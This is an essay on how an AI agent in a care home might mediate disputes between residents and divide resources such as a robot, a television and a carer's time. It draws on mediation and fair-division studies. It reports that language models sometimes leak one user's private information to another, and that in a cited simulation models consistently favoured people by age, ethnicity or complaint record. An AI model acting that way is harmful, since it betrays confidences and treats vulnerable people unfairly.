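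If someone cannot say what she wants, the agent could show her pictures of a toilet, a cup of tea, a garden and a person sitting beside a bed, and she could point to one. She may, however, point to the brightest picture or the one nearest her hand, so the agent should shuffle them and try again later. It should also remember that she can only choose from the pictures it picked, so she cannot ask to be left alone unless one of them means that.

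A representative can tell the agent things that sensors can't detect. Suppose Ada's daughter says that her mother was a night nurse for 30 years and went from bed to bed checking that patients were breathing. Ada may then be opening Ben's door to look after him. But the daughter may prefer this explanation because it is kinder than the others, or she may be describing her mother as she was ten years ago. An independent advocate has less to gain from any particular answer but knows Ada less well. Whoever speaks for Ada, the agent should attribute the statement to that person, writing "her daughter says", for example, and never "Ada says".

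Sources with different weaknesses are most convincing when they agree. If Ada points to the toilet on three separate afternoons and the sensors show her heading that way at night, the agent can be fairly confident. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should record that nobody knows yet what she wants, because otherwise the record will contain only Ben's account. It should then recommend something easy to reverse, such as a lit path to the toilet.

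### Secrets between the parties

By now the agent knows things about each person that the others do not. Cora heard Ben shout, so she can guess that he dislikes Ada coming in. But only the agent knows that he lies awake for hours listening for Ada, and he doesn't want anyone else to know.

The care worker already knows about the stick and why he keeps it, because that concerned someone's safety, but Cora and Ada don't need to know. The confidentiality rule in the Model Standards also forbids a mediator from indirectly revealing what someone said in a private session, and an agent will find this part of the rule hard to follow.

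The agent may use the secret to understand Ben and to look after him. It can ask him more about his nights, discuss whether an alarm would let him sleep, and avoid suggesting a timetable that leaves him unguarded when he is most afraid. It may not use a secret as leverage. If Cora mentions privately that she would settle for two nights a week, the agent must not steer Ben towards offering her exactly two.

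Ben decides what the agent may reveal. Before each private session ends, the agent should ask what it may repeat, to whom and in what words, and it should repeat nothing without permission. Ben might agree to "I sleep badly and would feel better with the robot nearby", which gives Cora something to respond to without mentioning Ada or the shame.

It can still give him away with a question or a proposal, if it would never have thought of it without the secret.

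| What the agent might say | What the listener could work out | A safer way to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| To Cora: "Could Ben have the robot between two and four?" | Those are the hours when Ada walks, so he is afraid of her | Ask both of them which hours matter most, and let Ben name his own |
| To Cora: "Would an alarm on his door settle this?" | He wants the robot as a guard | Ask Ben first whether he is willing to propose it |
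| To Ada: "Do you go into Ben's room at night?" | Somebody has complained, probably Ben | Ask what she does when she wakes up |
| To Ada's daughter: "Would your mother like a room further from Ben?" | Ben wants her mother moved | Ask whether her mother is happy with her room |

Before it speaks, the agent can ask itself whether it would say the same thing if Ben had told it nothing. It also helps to ask every resident the same general questions, so that no question singles anyone out. If Cora asks whether Ben is afraid of Ada, the agent should answer that it doesn't repeat what people tell it privately and that she could ask him. It has to give this answer even when there is nothing to hide, because otherwise a refusal would reveal that there is something. It must not lie by saying that he is fine.

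Trying to keep confidences may not be enough, because models sometimes leak one user's information to another. A safer design keeps a separate file for each person and gives the model running the joint session only a third file, which contains what each person has agreed to share. That model can't reveal private information it has never seen, but it might also suggest sending the robot to Cora every night at two without knowing that this would terrify Ben. A second model with access to the private files could veto such suggestions, but the vetoes could themselves reveal Ben's fear if Cora notices that every plan that leaves him without a guard is rejected. It may be better for Ben and the agent to agree in private on a few things he will request himself in the joint session.

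Secrets are most awkward if the talks fail and the agent has to decide who gets the robot. Ben's fear is a good reason to give him the robot in the small hours, but Cora cannot respond to that reason if she has not heard it. She might have pointed out that she feels worst during those hours. The agent should ask Ben whether it may tell her at least the general reason. If he refuses, it should either decide without relying on what he said or pass the decision to the care worker, who can talk to both of them. The explanation Ben hears before his first private session should also mention this choice.

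## Helping the parties reach their own settlement

Ben and Cora disagree about the television in the lounge as well as about the robot. Ben likes quiz shows and wants the volume turned down, while Cora prefers old films and wants it louder. This is a good dispute for the agent to start with, because neither of them has told it a secret about the television and they can undo a bad settlement the next evening.

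The parties may not need much help. Barendrecht (2026), in *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, reports that negotiation leading to agreement is by far the most common way people resolve legal problems. Formal mediation and arbitration together conclude only about 1.6% of these problems worldwide.

Leaving people to settle a conflict themselves works better for some than for others. Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999) studied how parents respond when siblings quarrel, and found that more conflict tended to follow when parents stood by. Younger pairs in particular behaved more antagonistically. Older pairs were less close when their mothers intervened in any way, though that could be because mothers step in more often when siblings already get on badly. The agent could give Ben and Cora ten minutes on their own and step in if one of them starts shouting or stops talking.

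### The steps

When the agent does step in, it can follow a four-stage procedure from *Mediation as a Method of Parent Intervention in Children's Disputes* (Siddiqui and Ross, 2004). Siddiqui and Ross based the procedure on formal mediation training and taught it to mothers of quarrelling children. The version below splits the last stage in two and applies the procedure to the television dispute.

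1. The agent states the ground rules and asks both to accept them. It says that it will help them talk but won't choose for them, and tells them what will happen if they can't agree. The rules can be as simple as no interrupting, no name-calling and no blaming. If either of them is too upset to keep to the rules, it tries again another day.
2. It asks each of them in turn what the problem is, and repeats back what it has heard. Ben and Cora have been arguing about "the television", but they have two separate issues, the volume and the choice of programme. The agent names both issues. It also points out what they agree on, which is that they both want to spend the evening in the lounge.
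3. It asks why each issue matters. Ben says that noise gives him headaches. Cora says that the film is the one thing she looks forward to all day. The agent then asks each of them to put the other's reason into their own words.
4. It asks them for ideas and lists them all before anyone criticizes one. It keeps its own ideas back until they have run out.
5. It checks that each of them can keep the agreement, using "what if" questions. What if Cora is ill and misses her film? What if Ben's headache is so bad that even the low volume hurts? They add the answers to the agreement, try it for a week and then talk again.

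The agent should say all this aloud in short sentences, because many care-home residents have poor eyesight or tire quickly when they read. In a small study by Shrestha and colleagues, 12 children practised mediating between two quarrelling characters by following a script on a screen, and their reading level affected how well they did.

The last step also has to cover people who are not in the conversation. Ada often sits in the lounge too. If gunfire in old films frightens her, Ben and Cora could reach a settlement that suits them both but leaves her frightened. They may not think of this, so the agent should bring it up.

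### A trade with numbers

Suppose the agent asks Ben and Cora each to divide 100 points between the two issues according to how much each issue matters to them. Ben puts 80 on volume and 20 on choice, and Cora does the reverse. A person who gets their way on an issue scores all the points they put on it, or half if they get halfway.

| Settlement | Ben | Cora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben gets his way on both | 100 | 0 | 100 |
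| Medium volume, and they choose on alternate nights | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Ben sets the volume and Cora chooses | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Cora sets the volume and Ben chooses | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The trade gives Ben and Cora 80 points each. Splitting each issue down the middle looks fair but would give them only 50 each. The extra 30 points each are the *joint gain*, which comes from each yielding on the issue that matters less to them. Nobody has to decide whether a point is worth as much to Ben as to Cora, since each does better by their own count.

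How much two people can gain this way depends on how different their priorities are. One measure of this is *integrative potential*. It treats each person's points as a vector, here **b** = (80, 20) for Ben and **c** = (20, 80) for Cora, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two vectors from one:

IP = 1 − (**b** · **c**) / (‖**b**‖ ‖**c**‖) = 1 − 3,200 / 6,800 ≈ 0.53.

The 3,200 is 80 × 20 + 20 × 80. Both vectors have the same length, so the 6,800 is 80² + 20². The result would be 0 if Ben and Cora had the same priorities, since they would have nothing to trade, and 1 if Ben cared only about volume and Cora only about choice.

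The measure covers only the issues on the list, which leaves out the company Cora comes to the lounge for. Wireless headphones would let her have her volume while Ben has his quiet, and if she also chose the programme, she would score 100 and he would still score 80. But the headphones would cut her off from that company. The agent would learn this by asking about her evenings.

### Why the agent should try this before it decides

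The agent controls the television, so it could impose the trade, but only if it knows the points, and it learns them by asking the same questions a mediator would ask. An agent that decides from what it has observed would probably notice that two people both want the remote control and give them alternate nights.

People may also be more willing to keep a promise they made themselves. *Mediation in Small Claims Court* argues that the most important difference between mediation and a court's judgment is that mediation rests on consent and a judgment on command. In *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics*, the type of forum that handled a small claim predicted compliance better than any characteristic of the case. Those disputes were mostly about a single payment. Willingness matters even more for Ben and Cora, who have to keep their agreement every evening,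 when it is easy to turn the volume up a little.

The main objection is that an agent with this much power cannot really leave the choice to them, because they know it will decide if they don't, and they may try to guess what it wants. The agent can reduce this problem by announcing a fair fallback before they start. Suppose the fallback is medium volume and alternate nights, which gives each of them 50 points. Neither has any reason to accept less, and both have a reason to look for something better. If the fallback instead gives the remote control to whoever gets to the lounge first, and that is always Ben, he can expect 100 points and Cora none. She would then gain from accepting almost anything he offered, and the agent would have put her in that position by choosing that fallback, even if it said nothing during the talks.

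### Parents who learned to mediate

Parents are the closest human comparison to such an agent. They look after several dependants at once, they control the toys and the television, and their children have to keep living together after a dispute. But parents seldom mediate, and usually use their authority to settle the dispute themselves.

Siddiqui and Ross tested what happens when mothers mediate, in 48 Canadian families with two children, whose average ages were about five and eight. They randomly chose half of the mothers to be trained in the four stages of mediation. The training took at most an hour and a half. A week later, each mother and her children discussed a recurring quarrel. The trained mothers used the procedure, and the others did what they normally would.

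The younger children gained the most. A younger child came up with the idea that settled the quarrel in seven of the 24 families with a trained mother, compared with one of the 24 others. Trained mothers supplied the idea in one family, compared with eight for untrained mothers. The older children did not lose their say, since they supplied it in 14 families with a trained mother and ten without. Nobody had told the mothers to support the weaker child, but Siddiqui and Ross think that the ground rules, the mothers' respectful listening and the talk about feelings did so. Three-quarters of the younger children with untrained mothers thought parents should settle recurring quarrels, compared with a third of those whose mothers had mediated.

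Other results were weaker. The same quarrel came back within a month in 10 families with trained mothers and 14 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Mothers and younger siblings understood the older child's reasons better after mediation, but nobody understood the younger child's reasons any better. A weaker party can therefore gain a say in the outcome while the others still don't understand that party's reasons. The discussions also took place in a laboratory rather than during a fight, and the reports of improvement at home came from mothers who knew they had been trained.

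Ross later took part in two more studies. One, published in 2007, covered another 48 families, and parents in the mediation group reported that their children compromised more often. In the other, researchers filmed families three and seven weeks after the training, and filmed the children negotiating without their parents seven months later. Children whose parents had learned to mediate were more likely to ask each other for a plan and to talk about each other's feelings. They were also more likely to settle quarrels in a way that gave the younger child what they wanted.

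Part of the benefit probably came from learning. A six-year-old gets better at negotiating with practice, and Cora might too. But Ada is losing abilities and may not remember yesterday's conversation. The studies are therefore good evidence that a caretaker with power can give a weaker party more say, but not that someone with dementia will keep that gain once the agent stops helping.

### The robot and the toys

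The toy-dispute study is the closest test of a machine in the parents' role. Shen, Slovak and Jung (2018), in *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening*, put 64 children aged three to six into pairs for a 50-minute play session with five activities. There were two groups, and a robot led the session and announced when to change activity in both, but it stepped into quarrels over toys in only one.

Both groups had a robot, so its presence alone cannot explain why the children in the mediation group did better. The researchers concluded that a robot mediator's key function was to flag the start of the conflict. Without a human operator to recognize that moment, an agent would have to tell a quarrel from a noisy game, or from two people in the lounge shouting answers at a quiz show.

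The approach may also suit some children better than others. Labroots (2018) quotes the researchers' caution that children from poorer households, who tend to have been taught less about resolving conflicts, might need a different form of help. The same might be true of residents who are not used to negotiating, or who have spent years in places where staff decided everything.

### An AI mediator in a dispute over a refund

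In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested an AI mediator that worked without a human operator. They recruited 164 adults in the United States to play the seller in an online dispute. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, said the wrong one had arrived and wanted a refund. The seller said the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. The two could bargain over the refund, the reviews and apologies. Each seller divided 100 points among these issues to rate their importance, much as Ben and Cora did. Sellers earned a bonus for getting what they had rated highly, but no bonus if either side walked away.

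The buyer was always the language model GPT-4o. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had another online worker as a novice mediator, and some had no mediator. In the disputes with an AI mediator, a small model rated the need for help from one to ten after each message. If the rating was above seven, a larger model, GPT-5, wrote to both sides. The human and AI mediators had the same basic instructions, and both could see how each side had divided its points.

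| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Ended with someone walking away | 47% | 54% | 58% |

The differences in that table are small enough to be chance, so the experiment does not show that an AI mediator produces more settlements.

It did find an effect on emotion. Another model scored the sellers' messages for anger, fear and sadness, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the combined score fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. It did not fall significantly after the human novices' messages. People often calm down by themselves, so the researchers compared messages before and after each point where the AI would have stepped in during disputes without a mediator, and found no significant fall. Positive emotion rose after the AI's messages, but the difference between the three groups was not significant.

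This result applies mainly to anger. Hale and Gratch compared the scores with human ratings and found a moderate correlation for anger (0.58) but almost none for fear (0.03). A mediator that makes a party too frightened to argue might therefore score well, and in a care home, missing that fear is a more serious mistake than missing anger.

The evidence on joint gains is weaker. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the more combined points disputants earned with the AI mediator compared with a human novice, but this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). A typical dispute also offered less to trade than the one in the lounge. Its integrative potential, calculated from the buyer's fixed priorities and the sellers' average ones, is about 0.08, compared with 0.53 for Ben and Cora.

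The gains may have come from the AI suggesting trades more often. It did so at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novices. For example, it asked whether the buyer would post a brief apology if the seller removed the review and gave a 20% store credit. But the AI could see both sides' priorities from the start, whereas an agent in a care home has to learn them from people who may not know them or may hide them.

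The experiment is more realistic than benchmarks in which software plays both disputants, because one side was a person, but no mediator in the analysed disputes had to calm two angry people. The sellers were adults playing a part for a few dollars. They could walk away, as people did in about half of the disputes, and nobody depended on the mediator for daily care.

### Which mediator behaviours help

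Researchers in Maryland watched real mediations, counted what the mediators did, and questioned the parties before and after. The state's Administrative Office of the Courts published two studies from this work in January 2016. *What Works in Child Access Mediation* covers parents in custody disputes, and *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* covers 116 cases, mostly small claims and landlord-tenant disputes. The table gives the main associations.

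| What the mediator did more of | Custody disputes | Small claims and similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the parties for their own proposals | More agreements; parents felt better understood and more able to work together | More agreements; less pressure; fewer returns to court to enforce the outcome |
| Reflect back feelings and interests | Fewer agreements, but parents worked together better six months later | Parties more often said that the other had apologized or taken responsibility |
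| Meet the parties in private sessions | Parents thought better of the mediator but felt more hopeless about the dispute | More pressure; less satisfaction; more returns to court to enforce the outcome |
| Offer opinions and solutions | No significant effect | No immediate effect; months later, parties were less satisfied with the outcome |
| Direct behaviour, explain one party to the other, take a side | Parents felt less respected; more hostile motions in court | Not analysed as a separate group |

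Drawing out the parties' proposals had the best record in both studies. In custody disputes, reflecting feelings on its own was associated with fewer agreements. But when mediators also drew out proposals, parents were more likely to reach a personalized agreement and to say that the other parent had listened, according to the Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*.

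This is a reason to be careful about the AI mediator's tendency to suggest trades. Hale and Gratch measured points at the end of a chat, but in the small-claims study, the harm from mediators proposing their own solutions appeared only months later. If the agent tells Ben and Cora that he should set the volume and she should choose, they may accept the trade because it is clever. They may be more attached to it if the agent asks Ben what he would give up for a quiet evening and lets him come up with the trade himself.

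The findings on private sessions raise a concern for an agent that relies on them, because bargaining entirely through the agent could leave the parties trusting it more and each other less. Still, Ben and Cora may each need a private session to say what they are afraid of, and separate rooms may be the only safe arrangement when one party has hurt the other. In the television dispute, the agent can hear each party alone first and then hold the bargaining in the lounge. Private sessions were rare in both studies, taking up an average of 2% of the time in custody cases and 8% in the others, so the results provide little evidence about mediations that consist mainly of private talks.

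The custody study also seems to conflict with the advice to set ground rules, because it counts introducing and enforcing rules as directing behaviour. But it grouped rule-setting with taking one party's side, so it cannot show which of the two was harmful. The trained mothers asked their children to agree to the rules, and the younger children benefited. It seems sensible for the agent to propose two or three rules and remind people of them sparingly.

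Neither study randomly assigned mediators' behaviour. The researchers adjusted for things like the parties' attitudes and whether anyone had called the police, but a mediator may still have moved people into separate rooms because the talks were already failing. Maryland's rules also keep custody cases involving abuse out of mandatory mediation, so the parties were on average safer than some of the people an agent would have to help.

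### When the tired or frightened party gives in

Suppose Cora is going deaf and is ashamed of it. She tells the agent that volume hardly matters to her and gives it 20 points out of 100, leaving 80 for the choice of film. Volume is really worth 70 to her and the choice of film 30, because she can't follow any film with the sound down. The agent arranges a trade in which she chooses the film and gives up control of the volume, and records it as a success with 80 points for each person. Cora actually gets 30 points, and would have got 50 from a compromise of medium volume and taking turns choosing the film. An agent that looks for joint gains relies on what people tell it, so it can do the most harm to those who ask for too little.

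Even people with nothing to hide change their minds. In the refund experiment, sellers restated their priorities after the dispute, and the two sets of answers were only moderately correlated (0.58). The agent should therefore ask Cora about the volume again in private on another day, and check whether she can follow the film at Ben's volume.

Tiredness is harder to guard against, because the agent doesn't get tired. It can keep asking patient questions until midnight, and Ben may agree to something just so he can go to bed. The agent can hold several short talks at a time of day when both people are fresh, rather than hurry him, since Siddiqui and Ross warn that a mediator who rushes a settlement may overlook an imbalance of power. It can also treat any evening agreement as provisional until each person has confirmed it separately the next morning.

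The agent should also look at how each dispute ended. Siddiqui and Ross distinguished compromises from "submission", in which one child simply gave up their position. An agent can record the same distinction over months. If Cora has given way in nine disputes out of ten and got nothing in return, her saying "I don't mind" is weak evidence that she doesn't. The agent can then ask the care worker to sit with her during the next talk, or stop mediating and let staff decide. *Md. Fam. Law. Actions. 9-205* requires training for Maryland's custody mediators to cover how to recognize intimidation and end a mediation safely, and an agent needs both skills at least as much.

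Some things should not be open to bargaining. Cora should not be able to trade away her evening medicine, or Ben his call button, however willing they seem. On other matters, the agent has no reason to insist on a settlement. In both Maryland studies, reaching an agreement made people feel better on the day but had no significant effect on any of the long-term measures. If Cora says she would rather have the alternate nights than go on talking, the agent should accept that and switch to the fallback.

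## Dividing a resource when no settlement is reached

An agent may have to propose how to divide a resource when talks fail or when someone cannot take part in them. Suppose the care worker has a free hour one evening. Ben and Cora both want her company and cannot agree on how to share it. Ada would benefit too, but she cannot follow the discussion. The care worker asks the agent for a plan, which she is free to change. The agent is now arbitrating and needs a rule for dividing the hour. Depending on the rule, Ada could get anything from none of the hour to all of it.

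### The same hour under ten rules

Suppose each person's well-being is scored from 0 to 100. Ada starts the evening at 10 and gains half a point per minute of the care worker's time, because she takes a long time to settle. Ben starts at 30 and gains one point a minute, and Cora starts at 50 and gains two. The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, but they show how much the rules differ.

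| Rule | Minutes (Ada, Ben, Cora) | Final levels (Ada, Ben, Cora) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 50, 90 | 160 |
| Envy-free division | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 50, 90 | 160 |
| Turns of 20 minutes | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 50, 90 | 160 |
| Greatest total benefit | 0, 35, 25 | 10, 65, 100 | 175 |
| First come, first served (Cora asks first, then Ben) | 0, 35, 25 | 10, 65, 100 | 175 |
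| Maximin | 53.3, 6.7, 0 | 36.7, 36.7, 50 | 123.3 |
| Need first | 60, 0, 0 | 40, 30, 50 | 120 |
| Nash product of levels | 25, 15, 20 | 22.5, 45, 90 | 157.5 |
| Nash product of gains | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 50, 90 | 160 |
| Lottery for the whole hour | 60 for the winner | 20, 50, 66.7 on average | 136.7 |

### Rules that ignore how people are doing

The agent can divide the hour into equal shares without knowing anything about the three of them. Nobody can get more time by exaggerating, and the agent doesn't have to tell anyone that their claim ranks below a neighbour's. The rule works badly when a small share is useless. If a bath takes 40 minutes, giving each person 20 minutes leaves all three unbathed. The rule also treats Ada, at 10, the same as Cora, at 50.

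A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. When every minute is alike and everyone could use more, only equal shares pass this test. The test is more useful when the shares differ in kind. Cora might take half an hour before bed while Ben takes 15 minutes at two in the morning, when he is most afraid, and each might prefer their own share although Cora's is twice as long. Each person judges the shares by their own preferences, so the agent never has to compare Ben's relief with Cora's. But the test covers only what the agent hands out, so a division can be envy-free even when Ada has good reason to envy the rest of Cora's evening.

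First come, first served is easy to check and leaves no room for favouritism. It suits cases where everyone can ask and their requests are of similar weight. Here Cora presses her call button first and keeps the care worker for 25 minutes, until more time would no longer help her. Ben gets the remaining time, and Ada gets none because she never presses the button. The agent can reduce this problem by entering a request for Ada when the sensors show that she is restless, but it then has to decide what counts as a request.

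### Rules that compare benefits or needs

To get the greatest total benefit, the agent gives each minute to whoever gains most from it, which means Cora until she reaches 100 and then Ben. The hour adds 85 points, compared with 70 under equal shares and about 33 under maximin. Someone who did not know which of the three they would be could expect to do best under this rule. But Ada gets nothing today or tomorrow, because the dementia that makes her evenings so bad also makes her slow to comfort. A modest error can also change the plan completely. If Cora really gains 0.9 points a minute, Ben should have had the whole hour.

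Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. The agent gives Ada 40 minutes, which brings her up to Ben's 30 points. It then divides the remaining 20 minutes so that the two rise together to 36.7 points. The best argument for the rule is that without it, the agent would have to tell Ada it left her worst off so that people already better off could gain more. But the rule puts no limit on what the others must give up. If Ada gained only 0.05 points a minute, she would still get the whole hour, which would raise her only from 10 points to 13.

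The need-first rule sounds similar but gives a different result, because it serves whoever starts lowest. Ada gets the full hour and ends at 40, while Ben stays at 30 and is now the worst off. Staff can apply this rule without estimating what each minute will achieve, and it is clearly right for pain or a trip to the toilet. For an hour of company, the agent should check again every ten minutes who is lowest, which would give Ada about 50 minutes and Ben ten.

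### The Nash product and its zero point

The Nash product rule multiplies the three people's benefits together and picks the division with the largest result. If "benefit" means a person's final level, the agent maximizes

(10 + 0.5*a*)(30 + *b*)(50 + 2*c*), with *a* + *b* + *c* = 60,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the minutes for Ada, Ben and Cora. Taking 0.5 out of the first bracket and 2 out of the last turns this into (20 + *a*)(30 + *b*)(25 + *c*). Each person's starting level now appears as minutes of care, 20 for Ada, 30 for Ben and 25 for Cora. With the 60 minutes to be shared, the brackets add up to 135. A product of three numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each bracket should come to 45. That gives Ada 25 minutes, Ben 15 and Cora 20.

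At this point one more minute of care would raise anyone's level by the same proportion, about 2.2%. This is the rule's main attraction, because it is a compromise between helping the people who gain fastest and helping those who have least. It can still produce odd results. Cora starts 20 points above Ben but gets five more minutes than he does, because her 50 points would take fewer minutes of care to produce than his 30.

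The result also depends on the baseline from which the agent measures benefit, even when the people, the hour and the rule stay the same. If "benefit" means only what the hour adds, the product is 0.5*a* × *b* × 2*c*, or *abc*, which is largest when everyone gets 20 minutes. Ada's bad evening then has no effect on the division. If the agent instead subtracts ten points from everyone, so that Ada starts at zero, she gets 33.3 minutes and the others get 13.3 each.

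Most work on fair division aims at equal treatment and ignores where people start, according to Boehmer and Kreisel's *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026). The alternative is to aim at equal outcomes and use the resource to even out the starting differences. Counting gains, or how much the resource improves each person's situation, fits the first aim. Counting levels, or how well off each person ends up, moves some way towards the second. Counting gains seems reasonable for a treat, such as an outing. When the resource is meant to relieve distress, the agent should count levels, and the home should settle beforehand what a level of zero means.

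Unlike the zero point, the unit of measurement doesn't affect the best division under the Nash rule. If Cora describes everything twice as strongly, doubling both her starting level and her gains, the division stays the same. *FairFRESH* (2026), a study of a system that recommends food to households, tested this by doubling or halving one member's scores. With a step-by-step version of the Nash rule, at most 1.5% of assignments changed, and the person with the altered scores gained nothing. By contrast, under the greatest-total rule, a resident who exaggerates can take time from one who plays things down.

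### One bed, or one rescue

An agent can divide an hour between two people, but not the last bed in a shelter. If two women in danger both need that bed, the agent can rank them or draw lots.

A lottery is fairer than a ranking when the two claims are equal as far as anyone can tell, because a ranking would then rest on something that should not count, such as who tells her story better. A lottery is also useful when the same person would otherwise lose every time. It is a poor choice when one claim is clearly stronger. If one woman has nowhere to go and the other can stay safely with her sister, a lottery could turn away the first.

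Choosing whom to rescue by lottery can save fewer lives. Suppose smoke is filling a corridor, the robot can lead out only one of two residents, and the other will die. If the robot has an 80% chance of getting Ben out and a 20% chance with Ada, choosing Ben saves 0.8 lives on average, while a coin toss saves 0.5. The robot should go to Ben. But if the home's staff know in advance that Ada would be left behind in every fire, they should give her a room near the exit. If the chances are instead 52% and 48%, a coin toss saves only 0.02 fewer lives on average, which is probably less than the error in the estimates, and it gives both residents the same chance of being chosen.

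A lottery is usually a wasteful way to allocate something that can be shared. If the three drew lots for the whole hour, Ada's and Ben's average levels would be the same as under equal shares, but Cora's would drop from 90 to 66.7, because she can't use more than 25 minutes when she wins. Two of the three would also get none of the hour.

Language models and people differ on when to leave a choice to chance. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, on a case in which two patients need the same kidney and one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. In an earlier study, 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to the patient without this history. The models chose that patient 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without it, and nearly all their other answers were for a random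 choice. Like people, the models rated the patient with the history as responsible for the behaviour, but they rated acting on this as more unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9 for people.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) offered models a coin toss between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. The models rarely chose the coin toss, and did so less often than people. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the different results to the cases, because the two patients in their own experiment differed only in the one respect that the models did not use. So a model may draw lots when two people differ only in blame, but rank them when one is older.

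For a care home, I would worry more about the ranking than about the lottery. If Ben falls because he will not use his walking frame, it is defensible to leave his refusal out of the decision, since frailty and fear affect what people can manage. But some of the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested always preferred the younger patient, whatever else differed. Extra training on human answers made models choose the coin toss more often, but more than 60% of the time they chose it in cases where people had not.

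### Turns, and a record of who gave way

Ben and Cora will want the robot again tomorrow, which makes fairness easier because whoever loses tonight can win next time. Taking turns also requires no estimate of anyone's well-being. In *FairFRESH*, letting household members pick safe foods in turn predicted their food choices almost as well as the Nash rule did (0.216 against 0.218 on the study's measure). The result was also slightly more equal, with a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same, of 0.097 against 0.106.

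Taking turns can also account for some people starting worse off. Boehmer and Kreisel propose that only the worst-off people choose at first, and that each other person joins once those already choosing have caught up with them. If the care worker's hour is split into six ten-minute blocks, Ada takes the first four and reaches 30. Ben then joins, and they take one block each. The final levels are 35, 40 and 50, which is close to maximin, and the care worker can run the procedure by hand. However, Boehmer and Kreisel also prove that when starting levels count, there may be no way to divide even four identical items between two people without one envying the other, even if each overlooks one item in the other's share.

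Fixed turns work badly when some nights matter more than others. Ben may need the robot on the three nights when Ada is most restless, even if some of those nights are Cora's. The agent can allow for this by keeping a record of past concessions. Each night it adds half a turn to both Ben's and Cora's balances, then subtracts one turn from whoever gets the robot. If Ben has it three nights running, his balance is minus one and a half and Cora's is plus one and a half. She then has first claim for the next three nights, after which both balances are back at zero.

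The record has to include what people gave up without arguing. If Cora says she doesn't mind and lets Ben have the robot, she should get the same credit as if she had argued and lost, because otherwise the agent would be rewarding people for arguing. But she should not get credit for giving up a turn she never wanted, so the agent needs to ask what she wants before it tells her what Ben wants.

The record should leave out help with basic care. Ada should not lose credits for needing help to reach the toilet, and nobody should be able to use saved credits to keep the care worker from a neighbour in pain. Taking turns also works only if everyone will still be there when their turn comes. A resident with two weeks to live cannot wait until next month for the garden room, so the agent should let her go first.

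### What language models choose when they divide things

If a home does not set a rule for dividing a resource, the agent's language model will in effect supply one. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared four models with people on ten small division problems from an earlier experiment. Each problem listed what a few people would gain from each of three to six items, and some problems also included money to divide. The models had to find the fairest division and answered each problem 100 times. The table shows how often the answers met each standard, and one answer can meet several.

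| Standard | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap between best-off and worst-off | 30.7% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Envy-free | 43.8% | 40.9% | 51.1% | 25.8% | 38.6% |
| Maximin | 34.4% | 33.3% | 24.1% | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| Greatest total | 12.4% | 24.3% | 17.0% | 36.2% | 16.8% |

The largest difference is in the first row. In one problem, three people had to share three items and five units of money, and one division made them all equally well off without wasting anything. About 55% of people found it. GPT-4o gave it in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did.

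Part of the reason may be how the models divided the items. Their explanations show them giving out items one at a time to whoever valued each most, which tends to produce a high total value but seldom an equal division. When Hosseini and Khanna had the models choose from a list of finished divisions instead, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude picked it in more than 70% of its answers overall. Llama and Gemini still almost never did. Telling the models to care about equality was much less effective, and even GPT-4o then minimized the gap between recipients in only about 17% of its answers.

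All four models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones. The closest follow-up, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), compared the answers of seven models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, with those of 150 people. The task differed in that each model played one of four pirates sharing a treasure and judged its own share. The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra did so 61% of the time, less often than a much smaller model.

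The newer models were stricter than people about which shares they found acceptable. In one test, each share was worth about a quarter of the treasure, or somewhat less, to the pirate who received it. When participants could see what everyone had received, people found 86% of these shares acceptable and GPT-5.6-Terra found 19% acceptable. The models nearly always approved of envy-free divisions and seldom approved of divisions that met only a weaker standard. When a swap would help both sides, the models made it over 80% of the time, and people made it less than half the time. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, though many people did.

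Han and colleagues argue that a strict judge of fairness is not the safer choice for vulnerable people. When items cannot be split, there is often no perfectly fair division, and a model that requires one may reject an arrangement that everybody would have accepted. For example, Ben and Cora might be happy with four nights for him and three for her. The study left out need, so it can't show whether a current model would give Ada more than the others.

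### Names, ages and complaint records

A model can also divide unfairly without applying any recognizable rule. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a robot had to take a document about staff leave to one of two personnel officers, whose offices were equally far away. One profile read "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and the other "Mary, 55 years old, American". Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently chose Mary, whatever kind of leave the document concerned.

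In a second test, the robot had a package for each of two people, again at equal distances, and had to decide whom to serve first. The profiles differed only in whether the person had a low or a high rate of complaints. Each model consistently put the same person first. A care home also has complaint records, and the same effect could do harm there. Ada would wait if frequent complainers went first, because she never complains, and Ben would wait if they went last, because he once complained.

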